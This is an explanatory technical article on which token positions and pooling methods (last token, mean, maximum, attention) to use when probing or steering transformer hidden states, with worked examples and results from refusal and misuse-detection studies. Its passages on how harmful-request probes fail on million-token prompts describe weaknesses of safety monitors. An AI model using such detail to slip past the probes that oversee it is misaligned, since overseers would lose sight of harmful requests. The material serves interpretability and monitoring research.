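# Choosing token positions for reading and steering transformer hidden states

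## What a hidden state at one token contains

A language model breaks text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes a list of numbers for each one, called its hidden state. Each layer of the network updates this list. After a few layers, it holds information about much more than the token's identity, such as the topic and language of the text so far, whether a request looks dangerous, and what is likely to come next. Researchers read hidden states, for instance to detect a harmful request before the model answers it. They also change them, which is called activation steering, for instance to make the model refuse or answer in German. Both uses require choosing which tokens to read or change, and even a prompt of one short sentence can have twenty.

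### One request as the model receives it

The request "How do I kill the lights in my room?" is harmless, but the word "kill" makes it look worse than it is. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same sentence as an example of such a request.

Before a chat model receives the sentence, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed arrangement of special tokens that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the template for Llama 3, the company's openly released model family of 2024. The prompt starts with a start-of-text token and a header for the user, followed by the user's words, a token that ends the message, and a header for the assistant. The model continues from there. Meta kept this format for conversations in Llama 3.1.

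The request takes up twenty tokens in this template. The numbering runs backwards from the end of the prompt, as in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which calls the last five tokens "post-instruction tokens".

| Position | Token | Role |
|---|---|---|
| −20 to −16 | begin_of_text, start_header_id, user, end_header_id, newline | opening of the template |
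| −15 to −7 | How, do, I, kill, the, lights, in, my, room | the user's text |
| −6 | ? | last instruction token |
| −5 | eot_id | ends the user's message |
| −4 | start_header_id | opens the next header |
| −3 | assistant | names the role |
| −2 | end_header_id | closes the header |
| −1 | newline | last prompt token; the reply starts after it |

The newline at position −1 is two line breaks, which Llama 3 encodes as a single token. The last instruction token is the question mark, not the word "room".

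### Layers and causal attention

Every token starts out as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table, so the same token always starts from the same vector. Each layer then adds to it twice. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and a small network called the MLP processes the result at each position separately. Arditi and colleagues write this as two equations. Renumbered so that $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, and without details such as normalisation, they are

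$$a_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}\big)$$

$$h_i^{(l)} = a_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(a_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Each step adds to the hidden state, making it a running sum, which is why many papers call it the residual stream. Akar (2026) points out in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, that this also makes steering possible, because a vector added at one layer carries forward into all later layers.

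The list inside the attention term stops at $i$ because a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This is called causal attention, and models enforce it with a mask that keeps later tokens from influencing the vectors of earlier ones (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*).

The request about the lights and "How do I kill my neighbour?" are identical up to and including "kill", so their hidden states at those tokens are identical too, in every layer. No classifier that reads only the hidden states at "kill" can tell the two requests apart, however well trained. The hidden states first differ at the next word, and only those at the last six tokens, from the question mark at −6 to −1, can draw on the whole request. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers, so these six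 tokens give 192 vectors to choose from. Each vector is large. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that one such vector in Google's Gemma 3 27B consists of 5,376 numbers.

All six tokens have access to the same request, but their hidden states may hold different information about it because each is used to predict a different next token. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at position $i$ into probabilities for the token at $i+1$. At the question mark, the next token is the one that ends the message. At −4, it is the name of a role. At −1, it is the first word of the reply, so the hidden state there has to contain the information that decides between "To turn off" and "I cannot". Zhao and colleagues add, citing earlier work, that a hidden state also carries plans for tokens further ahead. Because later tokens draw on earlier ones, a position can also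 hold information that isn't needed to predict its own next token. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which position holds what. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, read harmfulness at the last instruction token and refusal at the last post-instruction token.

### Why a template token is easy to compare

To find a property in hidden states, a researcher usually compares many prompts that have it with many that lack it. Template tokens suit this well. Hugging Face's announcement *Welcome Llama 3* tells users to reproduce the format exactly, so all properly built prompts end in the same five tokens. The hidden state at −1 always starts from the same embedding and has the same four tokens before it, so any difference in it between two prompts comes from the text before the template or from that text's length. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for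 selecting refusal directions, gives two reasons for reading at these tokens: they pick up less of the prompt's own conceptual content, and they lie where the model is preparing to produce its first word.

The last word of a text has no such advantage, because it changes from text to text. For example, Arditi and colleagues print a random sample of five harmful and five harmless instructions from their training data. Four of the harmful instructions end in a word with no punctuation after it, such as "computer" or "evidence", and one ends in a question mark. Only two of the harmless instructions end in a word, and the other three end in punctuation. Ten instructions are too few to characterize the full training sets of 128 each, but if the pattern held, an average over the last instruction token would mix the effect of harmfulness with that of punctuation. Arditi and colleagues avoid most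 of this problem by reading only post-instruction tokens.

A token that is easy to compare is not necessarily the right place to look, because the property may be clearer at another token. Position numbers also don't carry over from one model to another. Akar notes that the number of template tokens varies by model and that this can shift the best position for extracting a vector. In the Gemma template given by Arditi and colleagues, position −3 is the token that opens the model's turn, while in Llama 3 it is the word "assistant". Meta renamed the header and end-of-turn tokens in Llama 4. The end of the prompt can differ even within one family. The Qwen template printed by Arditi and colleagues has a newline after "assistant", while the Qwen2 template printed by Zhao and colleagues stops at "assistant". Before repeating a result at "position −1", it helps to print the tokens and check which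 one is there.

### Probes, difference in means and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a hidden state. Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight, add everything up, and turn the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. To train a probe, a researcher collects hidden states at a chosen reading position from prompts with known labels and fits $w$ and $b$ to them. (A probe for a whole text needs either one token that stands for all the others or some way of pooling them into one vector.)

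A simpler method needs no training at all. The difference-in-means direction is the average hidden state of one class minus the average of the other. For a set $D_+$ of prompts with the property and a set $D_-$ without it, at token position $i$ and layer $l$,

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{t \in D_+} h_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{t \in D_-} h_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Each combination of token position and layer gives a separate vector. Arditi and colleagues get 160 candidate vectors for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, from five post-instruction tokens and 32 layers.

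Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. Three harmful requests give (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), with an average of (4, 2). Three harmless ones give (1, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 2), with an average of (1, 2). The difference in means is (3, 0). It points along the first number because the averages differ only in that number. Its length, 3, is the distance between the two averages.

A detector can use this direction to score a hidden state by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products. The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. In the example, the harmful request scores higher in all nine pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, so the AUROC is 1. A detector that used only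 the second number would get 4.5 of the nine pairs right, an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance. AUROC is calculated without choosing a cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless", so a good AUROC does not mean that anyone has found a good cut-off.

The same toy numbers show the effect of a poor reading position. Suppose the researcher instead reads the last instruction token, which is a question mark in all the harmless requests and none of the harmful ones, and that a question mark adds 4 to the second number. The harmless average moves to (1, 6) and the direction becomes (3, −4). The AUROC on these six requests is still 1. But if only the harmful requests end in question marks, the same direction scores every harmful request below every harmless one, and the AUROC falls to 0. The direction mostly detects question marks, which the first AUROC did not reveal.

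### Steering vectors, and where to add them

A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to hidden states to change what the model writes:

$$h_i^{(l)} \leftarrow h_i^{(l)} + \alpha v$$

The steering strength $\alpha$ is positive to push towards the concept and negative to push away from it. In the first version of the example, adding (3, 0) with a strength of 1 moves the harmless request at (1, 1) to (4, 1), among the harmful ones. The vector $v$ can be a difference in means or the weights of a trained probe. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* builds a vector for a single word by taking the hidden state at the last token of the prompt "Tell me about" plus that word, then subtracting the average over 100 unrelated words.

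Steering strengths from different papers are hard to compare because the effect depends on the strength multiplied by the vector's length, relative to the size of the hidden states in that model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses a strength of 4 for most experiments, on vectors with an average length of 4,664. Davarmanesh and colleagues give −1 to 1 as the typical range, and when they take a vector from a regression, they first normalise the weights.

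The token $i$ in the formula need not be the one the vector came from. A researcher computes the direction at the reading position and adds it at the application position. Arditi and colleagues compute their refusal direction at a single post-instruction position and add it, at one layer, to every token. Davarmanesh and colleagues likewise read one token per layer and add the direction to every token. Activation Addition, an early steering method that Akar summarises, adds its vector at only one token position. Siu and colleagues treat selecting a direction and applying it as independent steps, and combine their own selection method with application methods from other papers.

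Under causal attention, a vector added at one token can change the hidden states only at that token and later ones. A vector added at −1 in layer 12 changes the hidden state at −1 from that layer upwards. It also affects the tokens of the reply, because they attend to −1 in the layers above. The hidden states at the earlier tokens "kill" and "lights" do not change, and the reply still attends to those too. Adding the vector to every token of the request changes these hidden states as well, so the intervention is broader and side effects are more likely.

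For the request about the lights, the researcher needs to decide whether to look for the property that the request is harmful or the property that the model is about to refuse it. The researcher then needs to find which tokens and layers contain that property, and where changing the hidden states will affect the output. A concept can be present in the hidden states even where steering has no effect: *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports this for concepts that are not aligned with the output. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering for continents raised the probability of the target word by 0.77, while for concepts related to parity the typical change was below 0.01. The paper traces the difference to the word scores that the model's output matrix produces from the steering vector. Steering raises the target word's probability if that word gets a high score, but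 the result is unpredictable if unrelated words score higher.

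## Reading a property of a whole text: last token, mean, maximum or learned weights

Some properties belong to a whole text, such as whether a restaurant review is positive or whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. A probe for such a property must turn many hidden states into a single score. A short review may have 150 tokens, and a prompt with pasted code can have a million. The researcher can read only one token, average over all of them, score each token and keep only the highest score, or train extra weights that pick out the tokens worth reading.

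### The formulas

Take a text of $n$ tokens with hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ at one layer, and a linear probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$. Last-token reading uses a single hidden state, the only one that can draw on the complete text:

$$s_{\text{last}} = w \cdot h_n + b$$

Mean pooling averages the hidden states and scores the average:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad s_{\text{mean}} = w \cdot \bar h + b$$

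Max pooling scores every token and keeps the highest score:

$$s_{\text{max}} = \max_{i}\,(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Attention pooling is a weighted average in which a second trained vector, the query $q$, sets the weights:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp(q \cdot h_j)}, \qquad s_{\text{attn}} = w \cdot \sum_i a_i h_i + b$$

The weights $a_i$ are positive and add up to 1. Training fits $q$ and $w$ together, so that $q$ weights the relevant tokens more heavily and $w$ is used to read the property from them. If $q$ is zero, every token gets the weight $1/n$ and the formula becomes mean pooling. If $q$ is very long, nearly all the weight goes to the token with the largest $q \cdot h_i$.

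Pooling can recover a signal that no single position keeps, even though the last token has access to everything before it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason: each hidden state holds information about earlier tokens only in compressed and filtered form.

For a fixed linear probe, it makes no difference whether one averages the hidden states or the scores:

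$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i\Big) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w \cdot h_i + b)$$

A probe trained on averages can therefore score single tokens afterwards to show which of them raised the total. The equality holds for the raw score, before $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, but fails if the probe contains a nonlinear network.

With a linear probe, the average of the token scores equals the score of the average hidden state. The maximum token score, however, can differ from the score of a vector built from the largest value of each entry across all tokens. Both methods are called "max pooling", so two papers that report it may have computed different things. Suppose two tokens have the hidden states (3, 0) and (0, 3), the probe weights are (1, −1), and the bias $b$ is zero. The token scores are 3 and −3. Their average is 0, which is also the score of the average state (1.5, 1.5). The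 maximum token score is 3, but the vector of largest values is (3, 3), which has a score of 0.

Because of causal attention, the requests about the lights and the neighbour have the same hidden states up to and including "kill", so any probe gives "kill" the same score in both. If that score is high enough to flag the request about the neighbour, max pooling also flags the one about the lights, because no later token can lower the maximum. The scores for "lights" and "room" can still lower the mean, and the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole request.

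### One strong token or many weak ones

To see when each method works, suppose a text has 100 tokens and each token's score is independent random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Texts with the property have a signal added to this noise.

In the first case, a single token carries all the evidence, with a signal of 10. This raises the mean by 10/100 = 0.1, which is just one standard deviation, since the mean of 100 noise values has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. The highest of 100 noise values is about 2.5 on average, so a token near 10 is far above the noise.

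Now spread the evidence out, with a signal of 0.3 on every token. The mean rises by 0.3, which is three standard deviations. The maximum also rises by 0.3, from about 2.5 to about 2.8. But the maximum of 100 noise values itself varies from text to text, with a standard deviation of about 0.43, so this is a shift of only 0.7 standard deviations. In terms of AUROC:

| Signal | One fixed token | Mean | Maximum |
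|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on one token at a random place | 0.51 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 on every token | 0.58 | 0.98 | about 0.7 |

The example understates how well last-token reading works. In a real model, attention can carry evidence from anywhere in the text to the last token, so the results in the first column would usually be much better. The example also slightly overstates how well the mean works, because neighbouring hidden states in a real model share much of their noise, so averaging cancels less of it.

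A single strong token is also harder to detect from the mean in a longer text. A token of strength 10 shifts the mean of $n$ tokens by $10/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, which is 1 at 100 tokens, 0.1 at 10,000 and 0.01 at a million. The token still stands out in the maximum, because the highest noise value grows slowly, to just under 4 at 10,000 tokens and just under 5 at a million. But with a fixed cut-off, the maximum gives more false alarms as texts get longer. A cut-off of 4 gives a false alarm on about 0.3% of harmless texts with 100 tokens and on practically all of those with a million.

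### Last token, mean and maximum on labelled texts

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared last-token, mean and maximum readings of truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, each text was a question from TruthfulQA followed by one of the true or false answers the dataset lists for it, and they pooled over the answer only. For sentiment, each text was the first 120 words of a Yelp review, and they pooled over all of it. They used no chat template, so the last token was the end of the text itself. Their probe was a difference in means, corrected for how much the hidden states vary within each class. They chose the amount of correction on one held-out set and measured AUROC on another.

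| Concept | Model | Last token | Max minus last | Mean minus last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.051* | −0.016* |
| | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092* | −0.007 |
| | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101* | −0.013* |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | −0.043* | +0.006 |
| | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078* | +0.015 |
| | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054* | +0.009 |

Asterisks mark differences that remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Max pooling scored lower than the last token in all six cases. Mean pooling scored slightly lower than the last token on truthfulness and 0.006 to 0.015 higher on sentiment, but none of the sentiment gains was significant. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that sentiment is spread over the whole review, which would explain why averaging does not hurt sentiment scores.

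Sadeghi and Becker's result for max pooling may depend on how they chose the direction. They fitted it to hidden states at the last token and then used it to score every token. Hidden states in the middle of a text have their own averages and spread, so a direction that separates the classes at the last token may not separate them elsewhere. If some kind of token scored high in both positive and negative reviews, it would often supply the maximum in both. They tested the mean more fairly, by recomputing the direction from averaged states. They also tried scoring by the maximum with a direction computed from averaged states, but this never beat the last token either. They did not fit a direction to the hidden states at all token positions, and they say their result does not show that such a direction would do worse.

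Max pooling did much better in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026), where the researchers trained the probe on the pooled states. Three experts had labelled 2,000 sentences from company reports and news articles for each of three topics, environmental, social and governance matters (ESG). Each sentence sat inside a fixed prompt that asked about the topic and usually ended in a cue such as "Final answer:". For every layer, the researchers reduced the hidden states to one vector by last-token, mean or max pooling and trained a linear classifier on it. A second classifier then combined the layers. Since they pooled vectors before training, they presumably took the maximum entry by entry.

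No method was best in every case. On environmental sentences, the last token in Qwen-3-8B had the highest accuracy, 0.951, but max pooling reached 0.950 and mean pooling 0.942. These gaps are within the margin of error of ±0.010. Max pooling scored slightly higher than the last token in two of the four models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-14B. The differences were larger on social sentences, where Qwen-3-8B scored 0.922 with max pooling, 0.911 with mean pooling and 0.903 with the last token. The last token also scored lowest in the other three models. On governance sentences, max pooling in Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score, 0.864, compared with 0.860 for the last token in the same model.

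The two studies got conflicting results for the maximum, most likely because their training procedures differed. Unlike a direction taken from the last token, a probe trained on pooled vectors can learn which entries stay informative after pooling. The ESG texts were also single sentences, which have fewer irrelevant tokens that could produce a misleading maximum than a 120-word review does.

In the ESG study, mean pooling was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt around the sentence. Hazenoot and colleagues tried seven prompt wordings for governance. The last-token probe's accuracy varied by 3.2 points in Qwen-3-8B, 4.0 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.8 in Gemma-4-31B, while the mean-pooled probe's accuracy varied by 0.6, 2.4 and 1.6. This makes sense because the last token comes right after the question, and its hidden state is used to produce the answer to that particular question.

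The mean was also better at measuring how much of a text is about a topic. Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs containing zero to ten sentences about the topic and checked whether the probe's score rose with that number. The rank correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 for mean pooling, depending on the model and topic, and 0.61 to 0.89 for the pooling method that had been most accurate on single sentences, usually the last token or the maximum. A maximum can reach its final value with the first relevant sentence, whereas an average keeps rising with each one. The best choice may therefore depend on whether the goal is to detect a topic or to measure how much of the text it fills.

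### Averaging text that the model writes

A researcher can also read the hidden states of text the model generates, instead of text it is given. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 captions of Wikipedia images, asked it to imagine what each scene would look like, and let it write 128 tokens. They took the hidden states from the final layer.

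Without training a probe, they used the language model's hidden states to calculate how similar each pair of captions was, and DINOv2, a vision model, to calculate how similar the corresponding images were. Their measure, kernel alignment, is high when the two sets of similarities agree. The language model was given no images, so high alignment means that its hidden states place captions close together when the scenes they describe look alike.

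The average over the generated tokens scored higher than any single generated token, including the last. Wang and colleagues also split each text into thirds, averaged within each third and tried 210 ways of weighting the three averages. Mixtures scored higher than any one third alone, which suggests that different parts of the text contribute different information. They found the same with mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and protein names, where they compared the hidden states with reference solutions or protein structures.

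The mean over the prompt tokens was about as good as the best single tokens near the end of the prompt. It scored 0.184, far below the 0.410 for the mean over the generated tokens. Causal attention may explain these results. Early prompt tokens cannot draw on the words after them, so the prompt mean includes hidden states that reflect only part of the caption, whereas every generated token can draw on all of it.

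Alignment also differed between individual tokens, rising as the text became more specific. The model tended to start with a generic preamble, then repeat the request, recall relevant facts, and finally describe the particular scene. A probe that reads one fixed position in a generated text may therefore read the preamble for one prompt and the description for another.

The mean also beat max and attention pooling on this measure. It may still not be the best choice for a probe, because kernel alignment depends on the overall similarity between texts, and a probe for one property may need only a small part of each hidden state. Wang and colleagues also warn that averaging can distort alignment between unrelated sets of embeddings. But averaged hidden states from generated text also did better than those from prompts at retrieval, ranking and clustering, which don't depend on the alignment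 score.

### Learned weights and prompts of a million tokens

Equal weights are a poor choice when a few words determine the property. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's language model, even when the requests were hidden in huge amounts of ordinary code. To limit the compute needed for training, they trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on long ones. In the harmful long prompts, the request came before the code, after it, or just before the last code repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

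Their attention probe first passes each hidden state through a small network, giving a vector $y_j$ for token $j$. It then applies several queries in parallel, called heads. Head $k$ has a query $q_k$, which decides how much each token counts, and a value vector $v_k$, which scores the token:

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{k} \frac{\sum_j \exp(q_k \cdot y_j)\,(v_k \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j \exp(q_k \cdot y_j)}$$

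The weakness of this formula is that all tokens share a fixed total weight. Suppose the harmful request contains one token with $q \cdot y = 8$, and all other tokens have 0. The harmful token then has $e^8 \approx 2981$ times the weight of each other token. It gets 97% of the total weight in a text of 100 tokens, but only 0.3% in a text of a million tokens, where the score comes almost entirely from the harmless code.

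Kramár and colleagues tried several remedies. Their MultiMax probe drops the weights and lets each head keep its highest-scoring token:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_k \max_j\,(v_k \cdot y_j)$$

Their preferred probe combines the two ideas. It computes an attention-weighted average within a window of ten neighbouring tokens, slides the window along the text and keeps the highest result. For one head, with windows ending at token $t$:

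$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \exp(q \cdot y_j)\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \exp(q \cdot y_j)}$$

Each token is weighted against only nine others, however long the text is. The window also suits evidence that spans a phrase. If ten neighbouring tokens in the 100-token example each carry a signal of 2, the overall mean rises by 0.2, or two standard deviations. The highest single token in the phrase scores about 3.5, not far above the noise maximum of 2.5. A plain average over those ten tokens is about 2, or roughly six standard deviations, because the average of ten noise values has a standard deviation of only 0.32.

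An older design by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues gets a similar effect without learned weights. It computes a running average of the linear probe's scores $s_j$ and keeps its highest value:

$$e_j = 0.5\,s_j + 0.5\,e_{j-1}$$

Each new token halves the influence of everything before it, so the average covers only the last few tokens.

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also set the cut-off on validation data, which contained only short prompts. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The last column below is the weighted average error over all their test sets, which also include conversations and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

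| Probe | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear, maximum of running average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Trained with attention, scored with MultiMax | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| MultiMax in training and scoring | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
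| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

The two methods that average over the whole text work on short prompts but fail almost completely on long ones. On short prompts, the mean probe missed only 13.69% of attacks and the attention probe 9.98%. In Kramár and colleagues' results for long prompts, the attention probe missed seven out of eight attacks and produced no false alarms, which is what dilution would cause. These results contradict the paper's statement that the probe triggers too often on long prompts.

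The methods built on a maximum find nearly all the long attacks, but most of them also raise many false alarms. With a million tokens, some harmless token gets a high score by chance, as in the calculation with the cut-off of 4. The probe that Kramár and colleagues trained with attention weights and then scored with a maximum had the highest false-alarm rate of the probes in the table, at 43.97%. Training with the maximum lowered the rate to 7.76%. This resembles the problem in Sadeghi and Becker's test, where the scoring rule also differed from the one used to fit the direction. But training with the maximum doesn't always keep false alarms low. A version of MultiMax with 20 heads was trained that way and still gave false alarms on 82.14% of the harmless long prompts.

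Rolling attention keeps both errors low without long training texts. An attention probe trained on long prompts does about as well, so the attention formula can cope with a million tokens. In the example above, the query would have to give the harmful token a score of about 17 instead of 8 to keep 97% of the weight, and training on short texts does little to raise the score that far. Training on long texts does raise it, but was 22 times as expensive because the hidden states no longer fit into the accelerators' memory. Kramár and colleagues also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to improve it. The best design had an overall error of 2.53%, but the differences among the best probes were not statistically significant.

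The table is less suitable for judging learned weights on their own, because the attention probes also contain a small network that the linear probe lacks. The linear probe may also have been badly trained. Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemma 2 9B on 12 public datasets, using training and test texts from the same source. Attention probes reached a median AUROC of 0.975, and their linear probe reached only 0.814. But a logistic regression from earlier work had reached 0.944 on the same datasets. Kramár and colleagues attribute their linear probe's lower score to training settings tuned for much larger probes. Compared with the logistic regression, the attention probes' advantage shrinks from 0.161 to 0.031.

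### When learned weights are worth training

Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, and when the answer becomes readable varies from question to question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. The probes had to work at any point in the notes, so the researchers trained them on texts cut off at random places and tested them on every prefix.

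Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance (25% with four options) at every layer and position. Attention probes could often predict the answer long before it was evident from the notes. On MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge questions, they could do so almost from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, their accuracy began near chance and rose gradually. Boppana and colleagues argue that the linear probes failed because an arbitrary token is unlikely to encode the final answer consistently. The model's tendency towards an answer changes at particular tokens, and an attention probe can give those tokens more weight.

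This is consistent with the good results for last-token reading elsewhere. The end of a review or the cue "Final answer:" is a similar place in every text, whereas a random cut in a reasoning trace may fall on a comma, a digit or half a word. The result also compares one token with many, so it shows that pooling helps in long traces, but pooling with equal weights might have captured part of the gain.

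Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used linear probes on plain averages of hidden states for two tasks. In the first, six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered prompts from BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and a separate safety classifier labeled each reply as safe or unsafe. Probes on the average hidden state of the reply reached an AUROC of 0.965 on BeaverTails and 0.886 on Toxic-chat, with only 600 training prompts per dataset. In the second, they averaged the first 128 tokens of each solution to a mathematics problem and predicted whether the solution would be correct. With 2,000 training examples, the AUROC was 0.779, well above chance even though most solutions were still unfinished at that point.

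Studies in which attention pooling beats the mean differ in several ways at once from studies in which the mean is enough. The most important difference is probably how much of the text carries the evidence. An unsafe reply is often unsafe over many sentences, and a description of a scene is about that scene nearly throughout, so equal weights lose little. They lose much more when one request in a million tokens of code decides the label. The loss also grows with length, as the 100-token example shows, so a mean that works on short replies can fail on long documents about the same subject.

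The choice also depends on the number and balance of the labels. In Llama 3.1 8B a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe on the mean fits 4,096 weights and an attention probe with one head fits 8,192. If a tenth of 600 training replies were unsafe, the query would be fitted with only 60 unsafe examples, and training could easily give high weight to tokens that those replies share by accident. With only a few hundred examples, or very few positive ones, the mean is the safer choice unless the evidence is known to be concentrated in a few tokens.

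Class balance also affects how good an accuracy score looks. In the ESG data, 1,462 of the 2,000 governance sentences are negative, so a probe that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of 0.731. The best score of 0.864 is best compared with that baseline. In the four-option task, the baseline is about 0.25. AUROC avoids this problem, but it does not reflect the choice of cut-off, which caused most of the false alarms on long prompts.

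Learned weights are useful for finding evidence when the researcher doesn't know which tokens carry it. If the position is known beforehand, as with the exact answer tokens in a reply that names a city, the researcher can read the hidden states there directly. A method that reads a concept well may not produce a good steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker found that in all six of their main combinations of model and concept, the direction that detected the concept best was different from the one that steered it best.

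## Reading whether an answer is correct: which of its tokens to use

A user asks a model "What is the capital of South Carolina?" and gets the reply "The capital of South Carolina is Columbia, which lies on the Congaree River." Whether this answers the question correctly depends on one word. With "Charleston" in its place, the sentence would begin the same way and the reply would be wrong. A correctness probe tries to tell right replies from wrong ones using only the model's hidden states, without looking anything up. It could read any of these tokens:

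| Token | Position | What the hidden state can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| ? | last question token | the question |
| The | first reply token | the question and the reply's first word |
| is | token before the exact answer | everything except the answer |
| Columbia | first and last exact answer token | the question and the answer |
| , | token after the exact answer | the same, plus the comma |
| . | last reply token | the whole reply |

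The first and last exact answer tokens are the same here if the tokenizer keeps "Columbia" whole. They differ for an answer such as "New Haven", which has at least two tokens, and the choice matters because a probe that reads only "New" cannot distinguish "New Haven" from "New York".

For the same reason, a score from any token before the answer can only predict how likely the model is to get this question right. If two sampled replies open with the same words, but one then says "Columbia" and the other "Charleston", both get the same score at "is". At the exact answer, a probe can judge the answer the model gave. By the full stop, the hidden state may summarise the whole reply, including the claim about the river, which could be wrong even when the capital is right.

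### Finding the answer inside the reply

Earlier work, including the steering method inference-time intervention, mostly read the last token of the prompt or of the answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of reading the exact answer tokens. It defines these as the tokens whose modification would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring anything the model writes afterwards.

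They had Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, answer questions from ten datasets without prescribing a length. The models always generated the most probable next token. A reply generally counted as correct if it contained the reference answer before any wrong alternative. For one dataset this rule missed too many correct replies, so a language model graded them instead. Refusals were left out.

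Next, the researchers located the short answer in each reply. Where the possible answers form a fixed list, such as "positive" and "negative", simple rules were enough. For open questions, they searched the reply for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to copy out the short answer, allowing up to five attempts, and checked that the result appeared word for word in the reply. They then trained a logistic regression probe at each position and chose the layer using validation data. The probes read the output of the MLP rather than the running sum, but preliminary tests showed no significant difference between the two.

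The probes did well right after the question and worse as the reply went on. They peaked at the exact answer and improved again towards the end, but not to that level. The last exact answer token worked better than the first one or the token before the answer, and the token after the answer worked about as well. The first four number columns below give the AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The last column compares the last exact answer token with the best of three other positions (end of question, last reply token and the token before that) across all four models, as a range.

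| Dataset | End of question | Last reply token | Last exact answer token | Token after it | Gain, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.86 | +0.01 to +0.09 |
| HotpotQA (several facts) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.85 | +0.01 to +0.05 |
| HotpotQA with documents | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.76 | +0.05 to +0.19 |
| Natural Questions with documents | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 | +0.01 to +0.09 |
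| Movies (who played a role) | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.82 | −0.02 to +0.07 |
| Math (word problems) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.13 to +0.18 |
| Winobias (pronouns and gender) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 | +0.05 to +0.14 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.80 | +0.03 to +0.09 |
| NLI (does one sentence follow from another) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.92 | −0.04 to +0.12 |
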